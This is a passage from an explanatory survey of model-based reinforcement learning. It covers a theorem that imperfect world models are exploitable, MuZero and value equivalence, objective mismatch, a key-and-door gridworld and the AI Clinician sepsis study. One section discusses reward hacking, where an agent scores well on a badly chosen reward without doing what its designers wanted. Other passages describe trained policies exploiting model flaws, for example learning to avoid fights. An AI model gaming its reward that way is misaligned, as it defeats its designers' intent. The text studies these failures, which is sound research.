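Over 16 steps, the imagined motion departed from constant speed roughly 100 times as much as real motion did. Prediction error is a different measure, which would compare the imagined state with the real one. Much of the departure came from a jump in the first step or two, when the model switched from real observations to its own predictions. Judging from the averages, the first 16 steps contributed about three quarters of the total departure over 64 steps.

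The friction test is more informative. Schäfer and colleagues varied the friction between 0.1 and 1.7 times its normal value. The policy scored about 650 at normal friction, less than half that at 0.2, and only about 200 at 0.1. The measure rose in real rollouts as the floor became more slippery but stayed flat in imagined ones, so a developer using it to check imagined rollouts would have had no warning that the policy was about to fail.

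The model had trained only at normal friction, so it could not have learned about slippery floors. Schäfer and colleagues therefore trained a second model at randomly varied friction, but its imagined rollouts were just as insensitive to friction. Each rollout started from only five observations, though, covering an eighth of a second. That is less than one cycle of the walker's gait and may be too little to infer how slippery the floor is. For the second model, the difference between real and imagined responses to friction was also too small to rule out chance.

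The policy trained with the second model walked well at every level of friction, earning a reward of about 930, even though the model's imagined rollouts didn't show the effect of friction on this measure. In another run, Schäfer and colleagues lengthened the imagined rollouts used for training from 15 to 64 steps. The final reward fell from about 955 to about 400, but one run can't establish that the longer rollouts were the cause.

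### Any difference in ranking can be exploited

The VizDoom controller took advantage of one particular flaw. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, from May 2026, asks whether a better model could have avoided the problem entirely. It defines exploitation by the ranking of policies. A model and the real world form an exploitable pair if there are two policies, A and B, such that

value of A > value of B in the real world, and value of B > value of A in the model

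The car owner's 50-month record meets this definition because it ranks continuing to drive above the monthly check. The definition applies even if the model overestimates nothing and no optimiser has found the misranked policies.

It excludes trivial models, which give every policy the same value, and pairs of equivalent models, which rank all policies in the same order. The VizDoom dream was nearly trivial at the lowest temperature. The owner's 20-month record is equivalent to the truth, although its values are too low. The owner has only one decision to make, so a model that ranks the two pure plans correctly also ranks every mixture of them correctly.

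The main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy along with all small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, every pair of models that are neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable. The theorem applies to the set of all policies with fixed action probabilities in each state. It also applies to the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best, so restricting the search to good policies doesn't remove the problem.

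The proof compares the gradient of a policy's value in the model with the gradient in reality. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the action probabilities increases the value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions, some small step improves the policy in the model but makes it worse in reality. This can be ruled out only if the gradients point the same way everywhere.

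Suppose a policy has two adjustable probabilities. Value rises by 10 per unit of the first, both in the model and in reality. It also rises by 1 per unit of the second in reality, but the model leaves this effect out. The two gradients are less than six degrees apart, but raising the first probability by 0.01 and lowering the second by 0.11 increases the predicted value by 0.10 and reduces the real value by 0.01.

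If the gradients point the same way throughout even a small region, the two models must rank all policies identically. This is because value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function in a small region determines it everywhere.

### The relation to reward hacking

In reward hacking, an agent scores well on a badly chosen reward without doing what its designers wanted. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 using the same kind of reversal, but with two reward functions instead of two transition models, and proved that it is unavoidable on large sets of policies. The new theorem covers both reward functions and transition models. The 2022 proof doesn't carry over directly to transition models because value depends linearly on rewards but not on transition probabilities.

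Any example of model exploitation can be turned into one of reward hacking. If we keep the real transition probabilities and choose a new reward that favours the states and actions policy B visits more often than policy A, the new reward ranks B above A, as the faulty model did. The reverse isn't always possible. For example, one reward function might reward pressing a red button and another pressing a blue one. They rank "always red" and "always blue" in opposite orders, but if the reward for pressing each button is the same in every state, no error in the transition probabilities can reverse either ranking.

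The theorem assumes the model has the right rewards, but agents such as Dreamer have to learn those too. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the gap between predicted and real returns with separate terms for errors in the dynamics and in the rewards.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

A reversal of 0.01 is unlikely to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also considers only reversals larger than a tolerance ε. The real world must prefer A by more than ε, and the model must prefer B by more than ε. For this to happen, the model's errors about the two policies must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must be larger than ε. The tight version of the simulation lemma limits each error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and δ is the largest total variation distance, no such reversal can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

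H(ε, δ) = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

For a tolerance of one unit of reward, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ.

| δ | Longest safe effective horizon for ε = 1 | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.76 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.909 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 0.969 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 0.990 |

Making the model ten times as accurate extends the safe horizon only about threefold. For DreamerV3's effective horizon of 333 steps, δ would have to be below about 0.000009. This standard is strict, since the best possible value is 333. Allowing reversals of up to a tenth of that value raises the limit on δ to about 0.0003.

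Even within the safe horizon, the planner can lose more than ε, up to 2ε. Suppose ε is 1, A is really worth 10 and B 8.1, and the model values them at 9 and 9.1. Both errors are at most 1, and the model prefers B by only 0.1, so this doesn't count as a reversal larger than 1. But a planner that follows the model chooses B and loses 1.9.

### Do optimisers find the reversals?

The theorem proves that misranked policies exist, but it doesn't show that an optimiser will choose one or that the loss will be large. In the example with two probabilities, the harmful step mostly changes the second probability. An optimiser following the model's gradient would instead raise the first by 0.01 and leave the second unchanged, which increases both the predicted and the real value by 0.10.

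Reversals can also be much smaller than the bound allows. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives two examples with three states and a discount factor of 0.9, found by searching through random transition models. The first had a δ of 0.81, a bound of 8.79 and a largest reversal of 0.66. The second had a δ of 0.64, a bound of 8.52 and a largest reversal of 4.35. The pair of models that differed more had the smaller reversal, so δ is a poor guide to how much harm a particular error will do.

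Experiments with trained agents give mixed results. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes an agent that plans a short way ahead in a learned model and replans at every step. When the agent swung up a simulated two-link arm, its predicted and real returns differed little across three training runs. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026) reports that DreamerV3 imagined rewards 50 times as high as the real ones on a maze task with very sparse rewards. But the real rewards were close to zero, so even a small error could produce a large ratio.

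A model that often misranks outcomes can still be useful for training. In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a video model of simulated robot tasks on recorded action sequences, both successful and failed. Given a random success and a random failure, the model ranked the failure higher about 29% of the time. Further training to match real outcomes reduced this to 15%. In separate tests on a real robot, practising in a model without this further training still raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, compared with 20 for a model with it.

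In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) reports the clearest recent case of exploitation. Kieto trained a policy inside a learned model of a battle game between two five-hero teams. Imagined games lasted 1,400 steps, far longer than Dreamer's rollouts. After each update, the policy played 60 real games as the radiant team against the game's built-in opponent. In two training runs, it repeatedly rose to about 30 wins and then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates.

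Nothing measured inside the model was useful for predicting the fall in real wins. In one of these runs, the correlation between predicted reward and real wins was only 0.23. The heroes' kills and deaths in the real games fell along with the wins, because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Training favoured avoiding fights because the model gave too much reward for safely gaining experience and deaths were penalised.

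Kieto removed the penalty for dying and added one for diverging from the policy that had done best in real games. The model also kept training on the policy's latest games. Before this, the model had predicted 1.79 times as many tower falls as occurred in the policy's own games, although it was well calibrated on its original training data. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 new games as Radiant, up from 33.7% for a policy trained before these changes. It won no games as the other team, but the supplied opponent also won none on that side when it played against itself.

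Some errors in the model kept the policy from learning a skill, rather than teaching it a trick that works only in the model. The model reproduced only 17% of the stuns that heroes inflict on one another in real games. The trained policy stunned an enemy before 7% of its kills, compared with 26% for the supplied opponent. Learning inside the model also didn't reduce the need for real experience. The project used about 46,000 real games, mostly to decide which version of the policy to keep.

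## MuZero and a test gridworld: which prediction errors matter

Much of what appears on the screen in a video game doesn't affect how to play it. Dreamer's model still learns enough detail to reconstruct each image, including clouds and grass. If a planner never uses those details, its model could leave them out or get them wrong without harm. But it is often hard to know in advance which details matter, and which ones matter can change with the task.

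### Planning without predicting images

MuZero, an agent from DeepMind, plans with a learned model that doesn't predict images. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained it on the three board games and 57 Atari games without giving it the rules. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, already played the board games at a superhuman level, but it searched ahead with a perfect simulator, which MuZero had to replace with its learned model.

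The model consists of three neural networks. The first turns recent images or board positions into a hidden state, which is a large set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a policy, meaning a probability for each possible move. The hidden state doesn't have to correspond to a real board position, or contain enough information to redraw one.

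To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures by Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Starting from the current hidden state, it follows the highest-scoring moves until it reaches one that it hasn't tried at that point in the tree.
2. It uses the model to predict the reward and next hidden state for that move, and then the value and policy there.
3. It includes the result in the average value of every move along the path.

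MuZero repeats this 800 times per move in board games and 50 times in Atari. It then picks a move at random, favouring those it tried most often in the search. The score that guides the search is approximately

Q + 1.25 × p × √N/(1 + n)

where Q is the move's average value so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p is its probability under the predicted policy. N is the number of times the search has tried any move from that state, and n is the number of times it has tried this one. The search therefore favours moves that look good, that the policy network recommends or that it has rarely tried.

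For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a past game, encodes the first position and feeds the next five real actions into the model. After each action, the model predicts a reward, a policy and a value. The reward should match the one the agent received, and the policy should match how often the search tried each move. The value should match the final result in board games. In Atari, it should match the rewards from the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what follows.

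MuZero's model has no explicit rules, even after training. MuZero uses the list of legal moves only for the real position, so the search could consider illegal moves or continue after the end of the game. But the policy network quickly learns not to predict illegal moves, because they never occur in the training games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in the board games. In Atari, it beat R2D2, the best model-free method at the time, in 42 of the 57 games, with about half as much experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on Ms. Pac-Man by Q-learning, without search, and it learned more slowly and reached a much lower score. This comparison is fairly clean, but it covers only one game. It also doesn't show that the model's predictions were accurate, because the search changed the training targets too.

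The effect of longer searches is more informative. DeepMind's *MuZero* paper (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) reports that increasing the time per move in Go from 0.1 to 50 seconds raised the trained agent's strength by more than 1,000 Elo points. A 1,000-point advantage corresponds to an expected score of about 99.7% against the weaker version. AlphaZero gained almost as much with its perfect simulator. In Atari, however, scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the Atari models were less accurate.

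### Value equivalence

A model like MuZero's can be wrong about how the world changes as long as it gets the values right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planning methods improve an estimate v of each state's value by repeated Bellman updates. For a policy that takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the update is

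new v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value estimates if they produce the same update for every pairing of a policy with a value estimate.

An example from Grimm and colleagues has three states. Entering state 1 gives a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so they are equally valuable. Suppose an action in state 1 really leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but a model predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0. If γ is 0.9 and the current estimates are 5 for state 1 and 6 for the other two, both sets of probabilities give the update

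0.4 + 0.9 × (0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 6) = 5.44

They also agree on any other estimate that gives states 2 and 3 the same value, and therefore on the true value of every policy. Yet the total variation distance between them is 0.4, for which even the tight version of the simulation lemma allows an error of 7.8, out of a maximum possible policy value of 10.

The equivalence depends on the task. If a new task adds a reward for entering state 3, the model predicts that the action never earns it, when in fact it does 40% of the time.

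The requirements become stricter as a model has to handle more value estimates. With ten states and two actions, a transition table has 180 numbers that can vary freely. If the model must give the right updates for every policy and five linearly independent value estimates, at most 100 of those numbers remain free. With ten such estimates, only the true model gives the right updates.

Value equivalence is most useful when a model is too simple to get everything right. Suppose the model in the three-state example must give states 1 and 3 equal probability, and the agent has two actions in state 1. Action B leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which the model can represent exactly. Action A leads to states 1 and 3 with different probabilities, so the model can only approximate it.

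| Model of action A | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | A |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | B |
| As close as possible to value equivalence | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The agent does best by returning to state 1 as often as possible. The maximum likelihood model makes action A look worse than B, so the agent chooses B and the value of state 1 falls from 7.06 to 6.10. Yet this model is better by the usual measures. Its total variation distance from the truth is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the model that leads to the right choice, which gives zero probability to an outcome that happens 40% of the time.

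Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a grid with four rooms, a ball-catching game and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity. Models trained for value equivalence generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited.

### Plans unlike the training data

A model trained to predict values isn't necessarily value equivalent. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) showed that a simplified version of MuZero's training loss puts an upper limit on the model's errors in policy values, so a loss of zero would make those values exact. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) measured how close trained agents come to this on two small control tasks (balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft) and the Atari game Breakout.

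Over short horizons, MuZero's learned models predicted the total reward for a series of actions almost exactly. The errors grew with the horizon, even for the policy that had collected the training data, and they were larger for actions that this policy rarely chose. In the cart and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search can't find a better policy if the model gives it a low value.

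He et al. then let the search explore freely by giving every action the same probability instead of using the policy network. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, to isolate the model's contribution. The search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It partly worked in the cart task, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. When the policy network guided the search again, the search did better than the policy network alone in the cart and spacecraft tasks, but not in Breakout.

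The policy network helps partly because it steers the search towards actions that the model predicts well. Suppose a move has a policy probability of 1% and the search hasn't tried it in 49 simulations. Its score is 1.25 × 0.01 × 7 = 0.09. A familiar move with an average value of 0.5, a probability of 50% and 24 tries scores 0.68, so the search still doesn't try the unlikely move. If all eight available moves had the same probability, the unfamiliar move would score 1.09 and the familiar one 0.54. The search would then try the unfamiliar move next, and a wrong prediction could make its value too high. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play limits the exploitation of model errors in a similar way.

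Earlier studies that He and colleagues cite are consistent with their results. One found that MuZero's predicted hidden states can diverge considerably from those of the real transitions. Another found that search helps MuZero mainly during training, by producing better data and targets, and that in most tasks a trained agent performs about as well without it. He and colleagues therefore suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from the model helping the networks represent values and policies, and that less comes from planning with it.

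That explanation doesn't fit Go very well, because a trained agent gained so much from longer searches there. He et al. didn't test Go, and their free search removed two networks that MuZero normally relies on. With both networks in place, searching beat the policy network alone throughout training in all three of their tasks. The model seems useful for improving on familiar behaviour but not for finding a good policy from scratch.

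### Objective mismatch

MuZero's training is unusual because it is designed around the search. Researchers more often train a model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, then give it to a planner that tries to maximise reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) points out that accurate predictions don't guarantee high reward.

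"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" trained 1,000 models of a pole on a cart and 2,400 of the half-cheetah with PETS, which plans with an ensemble. It compared the reward PETS earned using each model with the model's likelihood, which measures how probable a set of recorded transitions is under the model. When the transitions came from expert behaviour, models with a higher likelihood tended to earn more, with many exceptions. There was no clear relationship when the transitions covered the whole range of states. A planner visits only a small part of that range, so a model's accuracy elsewhere has little effect on the reward.

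Lambert and colleagues also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and searched for small changes that would make it control the cart badly without reducing its likelihood. They changed only the network's last layer, which has about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions were similar before and after the changes except at one point, where a small change in the model had a large effect on control.

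The attack shows that accurate models can control badly, but not how often they do, because ordinary training isn't designed to find harmful changes. Other runs give more direct evidence of a practical problem. When Lambert and colleagues tested the controller throughout training, its reward peaked at a very different time from the model's accuracy on new data, so choosing the version with the lowest prediction error could mean choosing a worse controller.

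One remedy, giving more weight to transitions close to the best trajectory, improved learning from small data sets but requires knowing that trajectory in advance. Training only on transitions very close to it made the controller worse, because the cart strayed into states that the model hadn't learned about.

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, proposed training the model and the policy to maximize the same lower bound on expected return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from predicted ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. An algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some hard exploration tasks. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey many other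 remedies but consider the best way to learn a model an open question. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable in a single fixed task but becomes critical when the environment changes.

### A gridworld with known relevance

Lambert and colleagues' trained models differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell which errors reduced the reward. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) studied this in a simulation where they could control the errors. An agent in an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six are the coordinates of two moving distractors, a colour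 that stays the same throughout an episode and a light that switches on or off at every step.

Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding random noise to the true dynamics, setting the amount of noise separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. They also trained seven neural networks. For the 48 noisy models, the planner simulated all 256 sequences of four moves and used the exact optimal values to score the state each sequence led to. It carried out the first move of the best sequence, then planned again.

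Total error is the average squared error over all 12 numbers during ten-step rollouts. Decision-relevant prediction error counts only the six relevant numbers and can give some of them more weight. The table shows some of the noisy models and gives the noise on the relevant numbers in grid cells per step.

| Relevant noise | Irrelevant noise | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
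| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.077 | 85% |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.235 | 37% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

One model with a total error of 0.151 succeeded 97% of the time, while another with a total error of 0.152 succeeded only 37% of the time. A third had more than 12 times the total error of either, but also succeeded 97% of the time. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error.

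Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm either. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, which removes any error smaller than half a cell. But noise accumulates over the four simulated moves. Each predicted coordinate ends up in the wrong cell about 1% of the time with noise of 0.1 cells per step, and almost half the time with noise of 0.35. This accumulation also explains why noise in the relevant numbers did more damage when the planner looked further ahead.

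Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the irrelevant numbers can't affect the planner's decisions, because it never uses them. The weak correlation between total error and success also partly reflects how much the irrelevant noise varied between models. Among the eight models without any irrelevant noise, total error ranks the models by success just as well as decision-relevant error does. The experiment therefore doesn't show how misleading total error usually is, but it does show that an average can hide a large failure.

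### When relevance is unknown

Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had designed the world. For the noisy models, a list of those six numbers worked as well as precise weights. But adding just the fixed colour to the list weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45, because the measure then included harmless errors.

They also tried to estimate relevance from data. They trained a value network using a learned model, then measured how much its output changed when they altered each number. About 40% of the resulting weight fell on irrelevant numbers, and the error measure based on these weights predicted success no better than total error. Error in the predicted value predicted success as well as decision-relevant error did, as value equivalence would suggest. But that calculation used the exact optimal values, and an agent that had those would already know most of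 what it needed to plan.

Which prediction errors matter also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues added a second task with two goals, where the colour determined which goal was safe and reaching the unsafe one ended the episode with a penalty. They compared a model with noise on the colour to one with similar noise on the switching light. Both succeeded 97% of the time in the original task. In the new task, the model with noise on the light still succeeded 97% of the time, but the model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, although its total error was slightly lower. Wang and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but the success rates went from equal to 15 points apart.

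For the seven neural networks, however, neither total error nor decision-relevant error was a reliable basis for ranking. One network, trained only on the six relevant numbers, had the lowest decision-relevant error but succeeded just 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to its rollouts drifting away from the situations it had trained on. The drift probably occurred because the network also received its own predictions of the other six numbers as input and had not been trained to keep those realistic. MuZero may avoid this problem by training on its own predictions for several steps in a row.

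In a separate test, a planner using a network trained on 12,000 random moves never reached the goal. The network's average errors were small, but random play rarely picks up the key, so the network hadn't learned the effect of picking it up. After a pickup, it predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying the key, on a scale from 0 (not carrying) to 1 (carrying). The planner treated anything below 0.5 as not carrying, so every simulated route through the door looked impossible. Averaging the error over all states hides this failure, even when only the relevant quantities are measured.

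The network trained with extra weight on pickups and door openings had the highest success rate, 79%. Ordinary training on the same data achieved 75%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues recommend checking these critical events separately and reporting the error for each part of the state.

Wang and colleagues cite He and colleagues' finding about MuZero as related evidence but did not repeat the test on MuZero. A 12-number gridworld also does not show how large these effects would be in a model that learns from images.

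### Taxi routes without a coherent map

A model can also predict single steps accurately despite errors that have no effect on ordinary routes. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with taxi rides in Manhattan. The records contain only pickup and drop-off locations, so Vafa and colleagues constructed routes between them. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict each turn from the destination and the turns so far. The models nearly always proposed valid next turns and could plan routes between new pairs of locations.

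A model could propose only legal moves without keeping track of where it is. Suppose it represents two corners as the same, and drivers at both can either turn left or go straight. Any move it proposes at one corner is also legal at the other, so the mistake matters only later, if one street continues and the other ends at the river.

Vafa and colleagues therefore compared what the models predicted after different routes. If two routes end at the same corner, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they end at different corners, it should recognise continuations that are legal from only one of them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, counts a continuation as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 0.01.

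The models did poorly on such tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by each model's predictions, it looked little like Manhattan. When they then forced the models to take detours, the models became much worse at completing routes. A detour puts the model in a position its usual choices wouldn't have led to, much as free search did with MuZero's model.

Some of these failures may come from the networks' design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used transformers with 48 layers instead of the 12 in Vafa and colleagues' smaller model, because keeping track of a position takes many successive steps of computation. The extra depth improved performance substantially, but wider layers hardly helped. The paper also changed the test so that no route required planning further ahead than the training routes did. Otherwise, a model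 with a good map might fail because it couldn't plan that far, and the failure would look like an error in the map.

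## Sepsis treatment from hospital records: planning on data that cannot be extended

An agent with a wrong model can usually gather more data to correct it, as when MBPO's robot takes another step or MuZero plays another game. Doctors can't try an unproven treatment plan on patients just to find out whether the model behind it was right. Researchers therefore have to use records of past care both to fit the model and to judge the plan.

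The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports hospital mortality above 40% for septic shock, in which fluids alone can't maintain blood pressure. Doctors treat low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

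### How the AI Clinician chose its doses

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) uses a model built from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. The researchers took up to 72 hours of each patient's record, split it into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm then sorted similar blocks into 750 groups. A patient's state is the group containing their current block, and two more states represent death and discharge.

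Each action is a combination of doses of the two treatments. The doctor can give none or one of four levels of each, which makes 25 combinations. Komorowski and colleagues estimated the transition probabilities from 80% of the admissions by counting how often each combination in each state led to each next state. The only reward comes at the end and is 100 if the patient survives and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per block.

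They solved the model by policy iteration. The algorithm starts with a random policy and computes the value of every state under it. It then assigns each state the dose combination with the highest expected value and recomputes the values, repeating both steps until no dose changes.

The table is large for the amount of data. It covers 18,750 pairs of a state and a dose combination, and the training set had about 197,000 blocks, from 13,666 admissions of roughly 14 blocks each. That averages about ten blocks per pair, and doctors use some combinations far more than others. Komorowski and colleagues therefore left out transitions seen fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose only among doses that doctors gave fairly often.

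Five records are still very few. Suppose ten dose combinations in some state all carry a 20% risk of death, and each has five records. The chance that all five patients given a particular combination survive is 33%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten combinations is 98%. Policy iteration would then choose a combination whose patients all survived by chance.

### What the evaluation reported

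To estimate the policy's value without using it, Komorowski and colleagues turned to importance sampling, which reweights the patients in the records to resemble patients treated under the new policy. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the stay:

weight = Π [ probability of the recorded dose under the new policy / probability of it under the doctors' policy ]

The estimate gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. The weighted version used here divides by the average weight, which makes the estimate steadier but somewhat biased.

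The researchers built 500 models from different random selections of the data and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence bound on its value, estimated from the remaining admissions. Picking the best of 500 tends to select a policy whose value was overestimated by chance, as in the two-action problem, but they then tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. They estimated its value there at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. The policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

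These values can be converted into death rates. Without discounting, a policy under which a share m of patients die is worth 100(1 − 2m), so 84.5 implies a mortality of just under 8%, compared with the actual 16.4% in these hospitals. Discounting lowers the implied mortality further. If the reward arrives after 14 blocks, it counts for about 87% of its full size, and 84.5 then implies that only one or two patients in a hundred die. The same discounted conversion gives about 17% for the doctors' policy, which is close to the actual mortality. The article notes that attempts over a decade or more to find new treatments that lower sepsis mortality had all failed, so it is hard to believe that different doses of two existing treatments would cut it by more than half.

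### Why the estimate was so high

A few months before the article appeared, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, examined this kind of evaluation on records from the same database. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-authored the paper. The team built its own policy with 750 states and found that only 25 of the 3,855 patients in the test data had received the recommended treatment throughout.

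Only 25 patients matched the policy because every decision in a patient's stay had to agree with it. If a doctor agrees with the policy half the time, the chance of agreeing 13 times in a row is 1 in 8,192. Even a policy of always giving the most common treatment matched only 167 patients. The 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 blocks compared with 13 for all patients.

Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy so that it gave the recommended dose 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% evenly among the other 24 combinations. No patient then has a weight of exactly zero, but this changes little. Suppose doctors give the recommended dose 20% of the time and another dose 40% of the time. A block with the recommended dose multiplies the patient's weight by 4.95, and a block with the other dose multiplies it by about 0.001. One block with the other dose makes the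 weight nearly 5,000 times smaller than it would have been with the recommended dose.

Their final test had about 20 times as many patients as Gottesman and colleagues', so it may have included several hundred close matches. If so, chance is a smaller problem than selection. A policy of never giving either treatment scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) took this as a sign that the model or the evaluation was flawed. The only patients who match such a policy are those who never needed treatment, and most of them survive.

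Gottesman and colleagues also evaluated their policy with the model itself. The estimates varied much less but were far too high. The model predicted a value of 70, but with their discount factor of 0.95, a policy that saved every patient would be worth about 50.

The finding that mortality was lowest when actual doses matched recommended ones is also weak evidence. When Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the two, they got similar U-shaped curves for their learned policy, for random doses and for no treatment. Most recommended doses are tiny compared with the largest ones doctors give, so the gap mainly reflects how much treatment the patient received, and sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often.

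### Hidden causes of treatment and outcome

A confounder, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome, can distort the estimated transition probabilities. If the states don't capture it, counting transitions mixes its effect with that of the treatment.

Suppose one state contains equal numbers of severe and mild cases, which doctors can tell apart at the bedside but the model can't distinguish. A drug lowers mortality in both groups. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones.

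| | Mortality, severe | Mortality, mild | Mortality in the records | Mortality if every patient is treated this way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 30% | 5% | 25% | 17.5% |
| No drug | 40% | 10% | 16% | 25% |

Most patients who received the drug were severe cases, so the records make it look harmful. A planner that counts transitions would withhold it and predict 16% mortality, but 25% of patients would die. More records of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise. A Q-learner trained on these records would make the same mistake.

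Gottesman and colleagues saw something like this. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The algorithm selected minimal treatment because it had hardly any bad outcomes on record, but that was because doctors had hardly ever tried it.

Komorowski and colleagues removed one obvious confounder by excluding patients who died after their doctors stopped vasopressors because they considered further treatment futile. Otherwise, the model would have learned from decisions that weren't meant to save the patient. No statistical test can rule out other confounders. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, add that confounding is a much harder problem for a series of decisions than for one.

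In a simulation, researchers can compare a policy's estimated performance with its true performance. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag learned a sepsis treatment policy from simulated patients. Importance sampling and a model fitted to the data both overestimated how well the policy would perform, and it performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

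### Coarse states

Grouping patients into states can create a confounder by discarding information in the records. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement with the original policy fell to 14%. Some disagreement may be harmless because several doses may be about equally good, but a doctor would have no reason to prefer one policy's advice over another's.

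Jeter and colleagues objected to the four-hour blocks because vasopressors act almost at once. Within one block, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The data for that block may then show normal blood pressure together with a vasopressor, and the model could learn that patients with normal blood pressure should get the drug.

They also built their own version of the system and showed a patient whose blood pressure stayed too low for much of a 15-hour period while its policy recommended no treatment. This evidence is weaker because their version may behave quite differently from the AI Clinician. It used one-hour blocks and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments and 40% of whom died.

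### The developers' reply and later tests

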